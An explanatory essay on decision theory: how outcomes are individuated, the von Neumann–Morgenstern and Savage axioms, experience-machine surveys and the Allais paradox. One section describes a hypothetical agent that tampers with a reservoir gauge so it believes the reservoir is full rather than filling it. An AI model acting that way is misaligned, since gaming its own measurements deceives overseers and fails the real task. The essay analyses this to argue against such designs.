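# Are preferences about the world or about interpretations of it? What the answer means for expected utility

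## What does expected-utility theory say preferences are about?

Expected-utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, a person choosing between options should list the possible results of each, multiply the value of each result by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the option with the highest total. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the modern version in 1926. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its best-known axioms in 1944. The statistician Leonard Savage extended it to choices where the probabilities are not given in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972).

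Decision theorists call the value in that rule utility, and they attach it to outcomes. An outcome is what the agent (the person choosing) ends up with once she has picked an option and the uncertainty is resolved. Outcomes can be hard to count. For example, losing a bet and losing a bet one very nearly turned down might be one outcome or two. How we count them matters because the same pattern of choices can break the theory's axioms on one way of counting and satisfy them on another.

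### A walk with or without an umbrella

The standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her options are to take it or leave it at home. The states, which she can't control, are rain and no rain. An option and a state together determine one of three outcomes: she ends up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet.

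Now some invented numbers. Let the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 7 and 0, and let the chance of rain be 40%.

| | No rain (0.6) | Rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 7 | dry, encumbered: 7 | 7 |
| Leave it at home | dry, hands free: 10 | wet: 0 | 6 |

Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, while taking it guarantees 7, so she should take it. If the chance of rain falls to 20%, leaving it has an expected utility of 8, so she should leave it. The two options are equal at 30%. A walker who likes getting rained on would have different utilities and might reasonably do the opposite on the same forecast.

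In Savage's formal vocabulary, "the world" is whatever the person is concerned about, and a state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is true, and an event is a set of states. His examples range from a rotten egg to the noon temperature in Chicago and the history of the universe. A world of one egg has two states, rotten and not rotten, and a world of a dozen eggs has 2¹², or 4,096. Someone who cares only about the single brown egg in the dozen could use either world. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the small world, but in the large one it is an event containing 2,048 states. Savage thought the larger world does no harm in principle, but he preferred "modest little worlds" for practical work. He found the largest candidate, the whole history of the universe, too vague to adopt once and for all. So the modeller has to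 judge what counts as a "relevant aspect" before calculating anything.

In Savage's scheme, an option is a function from states to outcomes, so the option and the state together determine what the agent gets. A lottery is simpler: a list of outcomes with their probabilities already given, as in a raffle with numbered tickets. A mountaineer wondering about the weather on the summit does not face a lottery in this sense, because even if she has good statistics, she has to decide for herself how far they apply to that day.

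### Where the numbers come from

The utilities of 10, 7 and 0 above were made up, and in the early twentieth century a group of economists called the ordinalists doubted that such numbers could mean anything. Schwarz explains their objection in the textbook chapter *Preference*. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns only how that person ranks the drinks. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8.

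The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a small example to show that averaging utilities requires more than their order. An even gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble has the higher average. But if only the order matters, we could just as well replace the 5 with a 10, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 to 3.

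Ramsey's solution, which von Neumann and Morgenstern later rediscovered, was to consider preferences over gambles as well as sure things. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the probability of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, and she is indifferent when the probability is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility must be 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery. Places outside this range fit on the same scale. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Amsterdam or some fourth city, the fourth city has utility 2.

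The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Someone who puts Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 will get 4 for Bangkok, which is again three quarters of the way up. Schwarz compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units to measure the same thing. The numbers also don't measure how much anybody enjoys anything. Two travellers might both be indifferent at 3/4 even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

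### The axioms

The procedure works only for people whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern identified. Modern presentations usually state these conditions as four axioms.

Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Many people balk at continuity when A is death, B is staying as they are, and C is winning $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

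Most of the later argument depends on the independence axiom. Suppose the agent finds B at least as good as A. Then, for any third prospect C and any probability p, she must find the lottery "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C". For instance, the traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam should prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to one between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Cardiff is equally likely either way, so it gives her no reason to favour one toss over the other.

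(Schwarz lists a fifth condition, reduction: two lotteries that give the same chances of the same rewards are equally good, however many stages the draw has. Other authors build this into the definition of a lottery.)

Savage's theory starts from states without given probabilities, and there the sure-thing principle does the work of independence. Take four options whose outcomes depend on whether some event E happens:

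| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If the agent finds g at least as good as f, she must find g′ at least as good as f′. Let E be rain tomorrow, X a book, Y a cinema ticket, Z a cup of coffee and W nothing at all. Someone who prefers the cinema gamble to the book gamble when both give coffee on a dry day should still prefer it when both give nothing on a dry day. In each comparison the two gambles have the same dry-day outcome, so that outcome shouldn't affect which one she prefers. (This assumes that picking a gamble doesn't change the chance of rain. Richard Jeffrey later built a theory that doesn't need this assumption.) The most famous apparent counterexample to both principles is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people's preference flips when the shared outcome changes from a large sum to nothing.

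### What the theorem proves, and what it takes as given

A representation theorem links axioms like these to the expected-utility rule. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. They proved that an agent's preferences among those lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Savage proved a similar result from a longer list of axioms, and his theorem yields both utilities and a unique set of probabilities for the states.

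The theorem starts with the agent's preferences, and the theorist derives her utilities from them. It doesn't assume that she consults utilities or calculates expected utility when she decides. As Schwarz points out, getting from here to "a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility" takes two further premises that the mathematics doesn't prove: that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the function the theorist recovers is the agent's true utility function.

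The theory also leaves open what the outcomes are, since no step of the proof depends on what is in the set of outcomes. If the set contains sums of money, the proof gives utilities for sums of money, and it works equally well for holidays or complete histories of the agent's life. Schwarz notes that both Ramsey's and von Neumann's methods assume the theorist already knows the agent's "concerns", his word for possibilities specific enough to settle everything that matters to her.

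### Coarse outcomes and fine ones

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a story, set in 1955, about academic contracts. Two of the contracts are for a full professorship at $5,000 and an associate professorship at $5,500. Suppose someone prefers the full professorship because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. Suppose she would also choose a full professorship at $5,500 over one at $5,000. These preferences are perfectly ordinary, but a theorist who defines outcomes as salaries must record that she prefers $5,000 to $5,500 and also $5,500 to $5,000, which is a contradiction. If outcomes include rank as well as salary, the contradiction goes away, because her two preferences no longer concern the same pair of outcomes.

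Treating outcomes as sums of money is convenient, and for some purposes, such as comparing investment portfolios, it may omit nothing that anyone cares about. At the other extreme, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about".

Savage's theory gives the theorist reason to describe outcomes in considerable detail. One of his axioms requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on which state they occur in. "I drink lemonade this weekend" violates this requirement, since lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. So the theorist has to split it into "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather", and then split again if it matters whether the friend sharing the jug likes lemonade. The sure-thing principle adds a further reason for detail, because it is plausible only if each outcome includes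 whatever difference it makes to the agent that things might have gone otherwise.

However, describing outcomes finely creates a problem for Savage's proof, which requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, one of those assignments delivers it on a cold day. Nobody could choose such an option or, arguably, make sense of it. The more finely outcomes are described, the more of these impossible options the agent has to rank.

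A second problem, which has drawn far more argument, is that a theorist who may distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes can count anyone's preferences as consistent. But if she distinguishes them too coarsely, she will judge sensible people, like the professor above, to be inconsistent.

### Three questions that run together

"Everything the agent cares about" could include a great deal, and people who argue over it are often answering different questions.

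One question is what preferences are about. Suppose the walker lends her umbrella to a friend and never hears how the friend's journey went. She may have wanted her friend to get home dry, in which case her preference is about an event. Or she may have wanted to be able to think of her friend as dry, in which case her preference is about her own view of the event, and a comforting falsehood would have satisfied it just as well.

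On LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of the informal debate, people put this in terms of map and territory. The map is a person's representation of the world, and the territory is the world itself. *Map and Territory*, the forum's entry on the phrase, also calls the distinction "beliefs vs facts". The slogan "the map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, and Yudkowsky (2012), in *Skill: The Map is Not the Territory*, illustrates it with a driver looking for a hotel. She may believe she is on the right road or that she is lost, and either belief may be true or false, which makes four cases. In the worst case, she is lost but believes she is on the right road, and keeps driving.

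Yudkowsky is writing there about belief. For preference, the question is whether the driver wants to be at the hotel or wants her map to show her at the hotel. According to a summary by another researcher, Rohin Shah, Armstrong (2020) argues in *Go west, young man!*, a post on the related AI Alignment Forum, that humans build mental maps and that their preferences are defined on those maps. When a new situation no longer matches the map, a strongly held preference may have no coherent extension to that situation.

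Another question is whether the agent's attitude is itself among the consequences of her choice. Suppose two walkers are equally wet, but one left her umbrella at home and is annoyed with herself, while the other never owned one. The theorist has to decide whether to count one outcome or two. Someone who thinks preferences are about events in the world can still count two, because annoyance is also an event in the world, though it happens in a person's head. The case is harder if the first walker isn't annoyed and merely judges that being wet through her own choice is worse than being wet through bad luck. Her judgement might be another consequence of her choice, or it might only be her valuation of the consequences.

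Another question is whether a preference is a fact about the agent or something an interpreter attributes to her to make sense of what she does. Many economists have identified preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. Which reading we adopt affects whether the axioms hold. If preference is just choice, completeness holds automatically, since a person who has to pick will pick something. But she may have no judgement about, for example, whether it is better for two more people to become literate or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Thoma's *Decision Theory* notes more generally that the requirement to maximize expected utility takes different forms under different interpretations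 of the theory.

Schwarz gives another reason to distinguish choices from rankings, even in simple cases. Someone who takes an apple over a banana because she thinks the banana is made of wax has not shown that she likes apples better. Offering a person a choice also changes what she believes, if only because she now believes she has the choice, so what she would pick may not match her current ranking.

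The LessWrong post *How to determine your utility function* also uses the language of maps, warning readers that a utility function "is not part of the territory" and that they shouldn't expect it to correspond to anything physical. The map in this case is the utility function, which belongs to whoever is doing the modelling (possibly the agent herself), whereas Armstrong's map belongs to the agent and is what she has preferences over. One can consistently accept the post's warning and still hold that Yudkowsky's driver wants to be at the real hotel.

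## Do people care about what happens or about how it seems to them?

Someone choosing between two futures can't inspect either, so she has to imagine both and compare what she imagines. Some people conclude that her preferences must be about what she imagines, or about how the future will look to her, and never about the future itself.

### The argument from inside the head

One participant in a LessWrong thread on utility functions defended this conclusion at length. Another had objected that a person can want her friends to like and respect her, which is different from wanting to feel that they do. The defender replied that her idea of "liking" is part of her mental map of the world, a bundle of behaviours she expects to see, and that when she imagines friends who secretly despise her, she is evaluating her own present reaction to a scene she has put together from memories. The defender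 compared people to thermostats. A thermostat keeps a room warm, but it only acts until its sensor reading matches its setting. The idea that its activity is "about" the room comes from whoever built it or is watching it.

People do evaluate futures in their heads, using whatever beliefs and concepts they have, so the premise is correct. But it doesn't follow that their preferences are about what is in their heads, just as astronomers who think about the Moon in their heads are still thinking about the Moon. Another participant made a similar point with gravity: someone can write down the law that governs the Earth's orbit on a sheet of paper that is itself going round the Sun. What people want if their concepts later turn out to be confused is a separate problem.

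In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a follow-up to the thread, De Blanc (2009) identified the mistake more precisely. He called a utility function "perception-determined" if it depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world, as pleasure minus pain does. A utility function that counts living humans is not perception-determined. The argument he attacked starts from the fact that the outside world affects a person's decisions only through her state of mind. It concludes that her utility function must take states of mind as its input, so that she can only choose between anticipated experiences.

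De Blanc answered with a diagram. A large box stands for the person's mind as she decides. Inside it are the futures she predicts, and inside each future is a small box for the mind she would have in it. The argument shows that everything she evaluates is in the large box, but not that she must evaluate only what is in the small ones. The large box also holds her predictions about how many people will be alive and which of them will have ice cream, and she can rank futures by those. Her preferences over lotteries will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms just as well if she does.

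### When belief and fact come apart

If a person expects her future beliefs to be accurate, both views predict the same choice. To tell the views apart, we need cases where she knows in advance that she will be deceived.

One commenter in the thread imagined a man who must choose between two futures for his sister, who is on Mars. In one, she is well but he never hears from her again. In the other, she is killed, and a chatbot with no feelings impersonates her in happy weekly chats. Either way, he will forget having chosen. The commenter said he would choose his sister's life without hesitation. A commenter on De Blanc's post proposed a harsher choice, between two pills when a friend is dying. The first pill cures your friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. The second, which you take yourself, leaves him to die of his illness but convinces you that he recovered and moved far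 away, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. If only future experience counted, the second pill would be better. The commenter presumed, without survey evidence, that readers would choose the first, but it is hard to imagine many people publicly choosing the second.

The defender replied that the man spares his sister because the thought of having her killed hurts him now, more than the thought of losing touch with her. This changes the theory from one in which he ranks futures by how they would seem to him once he was in them to one in which he picks whichever future is least painful to contemplate. Such feelings may well be real consequences of a choice, but he has this one only because his sister dies in the second future. The revised theory also seems to predict exactly the same choices as the theory that he cares about his sister. When another participant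 asked for a situation in which the two would predict different behaviour, the defender didn't offer one.

The defender rightly pointed out that the man never asked whether his sister would rather die than spend her life cut off on Mars. Someone guided by her interests rather than his own relief might have asked. So some of what people describe as concern for others is probably concern for their own peace of mind. But evolution gives us a reason to doubt that all of it is. Suppose one gene makes people want their relatives to do well, and another makes them want only to seem helpful, to themselves and others. People with the second gene will look for the easiest way to seem helpful, and their relatives will get less help. Selection should therefore favour the first gene, although nobody in the thread offered experimental evidence that it did.

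### An agent that can fool itself

JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, turned the same distinction into a problem in agent design. A programmer has a utility function over states of the universe and writes a routine, CalculateUtility, that computes the function's value from what the agent currently knows. The problem is what the agent should compare when it searches its available actions for the best one.

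Say the agent's job is to keep a reservoir full. It can tamper with the gauge, which will leave the reservoir nearly empty and the agent convinced that it is full. Or it can repair the pump, which will leave the reservoir partly full and the agent correctly informed. The reservoir and the numbers are invented, but the structure is JGWeissman's:

| | Utility of the true state | Utility of the state the agent will believe in |
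|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the gauge | 2 | 10 |
| Repair the pump | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximizes expected perceived utility predicts what CalculateUtility will return after each action. Tampering will make it return 10 and repairing the pump will make it return 6, so the agent tampers. An agent that maximizes expected utility predicts the state that each action will bring about and runs CalculateUtility on that predicted state before acting. Tampering scores 2 and repairing scores 6, so this agent repairs the pump.

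Suppose the tampering fools the agent with probability *q*, and otherwise the agent knows that the reservoir is nearly empty. The expected perceived utility of tampering is then 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 8*q*, which is more than 6 whenever *q* is above one half. The expected utility of tampering is 2 whatever *q* is, so a more convincing illusion makes tampering more attractive only to the first agent.

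Both agents have the same beliefs and the same CalculateUtility routine, and both do all their evaluating internally. The thermostat argument applies equally to each, yet they choose differently. So the fact that evaluation happens inside an agent can't settle what the agent is evaluating. (The second agent can still be wrong about the reservoir by accident. Its design only prevents it from choosing an error that it can see coming.)

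A commenter on De Blanc's post raised a more technical objection. An agent has only its sense data, so it must reconstruct the world from them before it can apply a utility function to the world. Any world-based utility function that an agent can actually compute is therefore a special case of a perception-based one. This seems formally right, provided that "perceptions" include those the agent has when it chooses. But with that condition, the objection no longer removes the difference that mattered. The second agent uses present evidence, such as a record of how the gauge works, to assign a lower value to a future that will later look perfect. An agent that cares only about its later perceptions has no reason to do that.

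### The experience machine

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described it in 1974 and again in 1989. A machine could give a person any experiences she wanted for the rest of her life, such as writing a great poem, or loving somebody and being loved in return, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would not remember plugging in, so nothing would spoil the illusion. Other people could use machines too, so nobody would need her to stay out. Nozick asked whether she would plug in.

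Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument this way: if hedonism is true, plugging into the machine would be best for a person, but it wouldn't be, so hedonism is false. Nozick denied that he was arguing from what people desire. He thought that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it. Feldman reads the 1974 text as making a psychological claim, that reality matters *to us*. The psychological claim is the relevant one for the question of what preferences are about. It is also easier to support, because someone's refusal to plug in is fairly direct evidence that they value reality, even if it may be poor evidence that reality is valuable.

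Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine, at least when the question follows Nozick's wording. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

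However, about a third of Weijers's refusers had not accepted the terms of the question, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Typically, they worried that the machine might break down. Others wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside. Neither answer helps to test hedonism, but the second is excellent evidence that some people care about what happens. Someone who stays out of the machine because her children need her cares about what happens to them, and a perfect simulation of happy children would not satisfy her. Several of the later surveys excluded the clearest preferences about the world by telling participants to ignore the effects on family and friends and to say what would be best for the person choosing.

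### How much is status quo bias?

People might also refuse the machine only because they dislike upheaval. Psychologists have found status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, in many settings. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four scenarios from the original 1988 study with two samples of just over 300 Americans, and reports strong support for the bias in three of the scenarios.

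The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's story in an experiment that The Chronicle of Higher Education described. He asked undergraduates, 24 in each condition, to imagine that a man comes to their door, explains that their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they want to be unplugged. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

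Later works, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compare the 13% with the 84% who refuse Nozick's machine, and treat the contrast as evidence of status quo bias. The comparison is unfair because the 13% comes from the prison condition, and a person can value reality a good deal without wanting to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is more puzzling, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. Neither a taste for pleasure nor a taste for reality explains that very well. De Brigard's explanation was that people value the life they have, even if it is virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an influence. The percentages are rough, though, because each condition had 24 students. The usual 95% interval around the 54% runs from about 35% to 72%.

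Weijers tried to take the status quo out of the choice altogether. His participants advised a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and who must now settle in one or the other. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. This time 54.5% recommended the machine. (Rowland, discussed below, gives the sample as 82. Weijers's own notes imply 77, which fits better, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.)

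That is a large change from the 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine, but several things changed at once. In a talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributed 16 points of a 40-percentage-point difference to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to neutralizing the status quo. The last figure is uncertain. In a 2011 round of the experiment, 75 of 124 participants recommended the machine with the status quo neutralized and 45 of 93 without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051, one-tailed). In the 2012 round, the same comparison appears to have produced no significant difference. Weijers had earlier argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias was the best explanation of why people refuse, but by his later figures it explains roughly a third of the gap.

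Basil Smith, another philosopher, doubted that the remaining preference for the familiar was a bias. He argued that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by unplugging, and that it is rational to hold on to people one loves. But those people were simulations. A woman who learns that her husband is part of a program and stays for his sake either wants the experience of being married to him or thinks a simulated husband is real enough to care about, and the experiment can't show which.

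### People, and reality at equal pleasure

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports two online surveys that followed up Smith's suggestion. In the first, 140 Americans were asked to judge only whether it would be best for themselves to enter a machine permanently. It would give them vastly more enjoyable lives, including "enhanced versions" of all their favourite people. 42% would accept and 58% would refuse. In the second, 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact either way. In this version, 68% would accept.

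Weijers took this as evidence that reality matters less than Nozick thought, and that it loses about half its appeal once the people one knows have left it. That is a fair reading if "reality" means the physical world in general. But the result is also evidence against the idea that people care only about how things seem. The machine in the first survey already offered the experience of friends and family, in improved form. If participants had wanted only that experience from other people, the departure of their friends and family should have changed few minds, but it changed the result by 26 points. Apparently many participants wanted to be with the actual people, and saw less reason to stay out of the machine once that was impossible.

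Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found a different weakness in the Boris survey. Its machine life was much more pleasant than the real one, so someone could value both reality and pleasure and still recommend the machine. Many people do seem to weigh the two, since far more of De Brigard's students chose reality when it meant Monaco than when it meant prison. Rowland therefore made Boris's two possible lives equally long and equally happy. Both would be new to him, so neither was the status quo. Of 81 online participants, 73 (90%) recommended the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

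The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. The objection has some merit, but Rowland also asked participants for written reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent participants would also have split about evenly between the two answers.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, raise a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so even a person who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how strongly people care about reality. It does suggest that most of them give reality some weight, if only as a hedge, since someone who cared only about how things seemed to her would have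 no reason to hedge.

Small changes to the story can still change people's answers substantially. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of participants choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so they give up less by taking it. They would still know whether their friends were alive, but would feel happier than the facts warranted.

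### Agents who want only the experience

Together, the surveys make it hard to argue that human preferences are always about how things seem. But they also show that people would give up contact with reality for enough pleasure, and sometimes just to keep the life they are used to. Most people seem to care about both what happens and how it seems to them, in proportions that vary from person to person. In Weijers's first online survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, although he warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests.

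Expected-utility theory doesn't determine how much people should care about what happens and how much about how it seems to them. JGWeissman's advice applies to people who care about states of the universe and not only about their own experience. Someone who cares only about her experience can assign her utilities to experiences, and her preferences will be as consistent as anyone else's. She would prefer the tampered gauge and take the second pill, which is consistent with the theory even if her friend objects. But even her preferences are about something beyond her present picture of the future, because she wants to have pleasant experiences and can be wrong about which pill will provide them.

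## Can certainty or regret be counted as part of an outcome?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices. Many people's answers to them violate expected-utility theory if the outcomes are only sums of money, but may satisfy it if the outcomes also include feelings such as reassurance or regret.

### Allais's two choices

In the usual presentation, an urn holds 100 numbered balls and the prize depends on which ball comes up. A person chooses between 1A and 1B, then separately between 2A and 2B. The prizes are in millions of francs.

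| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2B | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Option 1A guarantees 100 million. Option 1B gives a 10% chance of 500 million, but also a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, the person will probably get nothing either way, and 2B offers a 10% chance of 500 million instead of 2A's 11% chance of 100 million. Allais favoured 1A and 2B.

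The sure-thing principle rules out this combination. 1A and 1B pay the same as each other on balls 12 to 100, and so do 2A and 2B. If we cover up the last column, the two choices are identical, so a person who picks A in one should pick A in the other.

No utility function over money can make the combination consistent. Write *u* for the utility of a prize. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

*u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0) + 0.89 *u*(100).

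Subtracting 0.89 *u*(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Preferring 2B to 2A means that

0.10 *u*(500) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(100) + 0.89 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(100).

This is the reverse of the first result. If *u*(0) is 0 and *u*(100) is 1, the first preference requires *u*(500) to be below 1.1 and the second requires it to be above 1.1. The contradiction holds no matter how much less the fifth hundred million is worth than the first.

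Allais described only lotteries, with prizes and probabilities but no urn. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that adding the urn makes the paradox a challenge to the sure-thing principle instead of the independence axiom. The two are mathematically distinct, although philosophers usually discuss the paradox as if they were the same. The urn also adds the assumption that the same ball determines the outcome of both options in a choice, which will matter for regret.

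### Allais's reasons

Allais's first reason for choosing 1A and 2B was the certainty of 1A. A very prudent person may not want to risk a guaranteed fortune, even at odds of 99 to 1. In the second choice neither option is guaranteed, so she can reasonably choose the one with the larger prize.

His second reason was that the chances in a lottery can complement each other, so we shouldn't evaluate them one at a time. The value of an 11% chance of 100 million depends on whether the other 89% brings 100 million or nothing. Similarly, the 1% chance of nothing is the only such chance in 1B, but in 2B it is part of a 90% chance of nothing. This argument is more general than the first because it can apply where no outcome is certain.

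Allais meant these as reasons a rational person could have. Mongin's *The Allais paradox* traces the paradox to a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where nearly everyone already agreed that expected-utility theory described real people poorly. Participants disagreed about whether rational people should follow it. By a widely accepted account, Allais put the problem to Savage on the fringes of the conference, and Savage's answers violated his own theory.

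The share of people who choose as Allais did varies between experiments. He found violations of the theory in 46% of the replies to a poll he ran in 1952. In the early laboratory studies that Mongin reviews, the rate was mostly between 27% and 42%, although Kahneman and Tversky got 61% with carefully chosen numbers.

Slovic and Tversky tested whether the choices survive reflection by showing people an argument against their initial answers and letting them choose again. The second time, 17 of 29 made Allais's choices. But other participants, who rated the arguments before choosing, tended to favour Allais's arguments and then choose in line with expected utility. People don't seem to move reliably in either direction when they reflect.

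### A utility of certainty

The paradox also led to an argument on LessWrong about what can count as an outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, used dollars and different odds:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

Choice 2 is a 34% chance of getting to play choice 1, since 34% of 33/34 is 33%. Independence therefore requires the same letter both times. (Strictly, this is closer to a second counterexample of Allais's, which researchers now call the common ratio effect. Mongin reports that it produces clearly higher rates of violation than the 100-ball version.)

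In both choices, A is better if going from nothing to $24,000 adds more than 33 times as much utility as going from $24,000 to $27,000. Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should pick A twice, and a millionaire should probably pick B twice. Yudkowsky objected only to picking 1A and 2B together, and argued that a trader could exploit anyone who did.

One reader replied that certainty "is a form of utility, too". Another wrote it into the algebra by adding a term to the first inequality:

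*U*($24,000) + *U*(Certainty) > 33/34 *U*($27,000) + 1/34 *U*($0).

This does remove the contradiction if the new term is large enough. For someone who values every dollar equally, 1B is worth about $26,206, so certainty would have to be worth more than $2,206 to her. (The reader set the threshold at one thirty-fourth of the utility of $27,000, or $794, which isn't enough.)

Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Zut Allais!* that this was a mistake about types. Utilities belong to outcomes, which are definite states of the world, and a probability of 1 is not an outcome. He granted that a sure thing gives people a warm feeling of reassurance, but said that paying for that feeling put their intuitions ahead of their goal. He then replaced the $24,000 with 24,000 lives and asked whether readers would still put the feeling first.

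Nick Tarleton, a commenter, thought "*U*(Certainty)" was shorthand for the utility of *feeling* certain. Another commenter, Brownbat, couldn't see why certainty wasn't a state of the world like any other. Brownbat argued that if the problem was that certainty is only a means to other things, the same is true of money, which is valuable because we can spend it.

Yudkowsky was right that the probability isn't part of the outcome, since "100%" describes the option a person picks, not something she ends up with. But she does end up either reassured or not, and she can predict which when she chooses, just as she can predict whether she will get wet. If she cares about being reassured, leaving it out of the outcome is as arbitrary as leaving out the umbrella.

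The example with lives is about how much the feeling is worth. Someone who counts every life equally and still picks 1A for her peace of mind is putting that peace of mind ahead of about 2,206 lives, which hardly anyone would defend. But the feeling doesn't always have to outweigh so much. If a person's utility for money makes B only slightly better than A, a slight feeling of reassurance is enough to make her choose A in the first choice and still choose B in the second.

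Brownbat had defended the term but suggested another way to support the objection. If people made the same choices however large the prizes, the utility of certainty would have to grow without limit, and it is hard to believe that anybody values certainty that much.

The next day, in *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky (2008) conceded that if someone cares most about feeling good about a decision, then any decision that feels good is the right one for her. By then the disagreement was mostly about how much weight such feelings should get. Tarleton gave them none, but thought it misleading to call Allais's choices irrational without adding "if utility is solely a function of money".

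### Zero with regret

For other readers, the feeling is regret after a loss. Someone who takes 1B and gets nothing knows she could have had $24,000, whereas someone who loses on 2B can tell herself that she would probably have lost anyway. One reader said they might take 1A simply to avoid explaining how they had lost $24,000 on a gamble.

Another measured utility in thousands of dollars and assigned 0 to an ordinary zero and −1,000 to a zero with guilt. With these values, 1A beats 1B and 2B beats 2A without contradiction. Any value below −75 for the zero with guilt gives the same result, since 34 × 24 is 75 less than 33 × 27. But this means losing on 1B has to feel as bad as being fined more than $75,000, which is over three times the prize she gave up.

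Philosophers have discussed the same move using Allais's urn. They split the outcome "0" on ball 11 in two:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | 500 | 0 with regret | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2B | 500 | 0 without regret | 0 |

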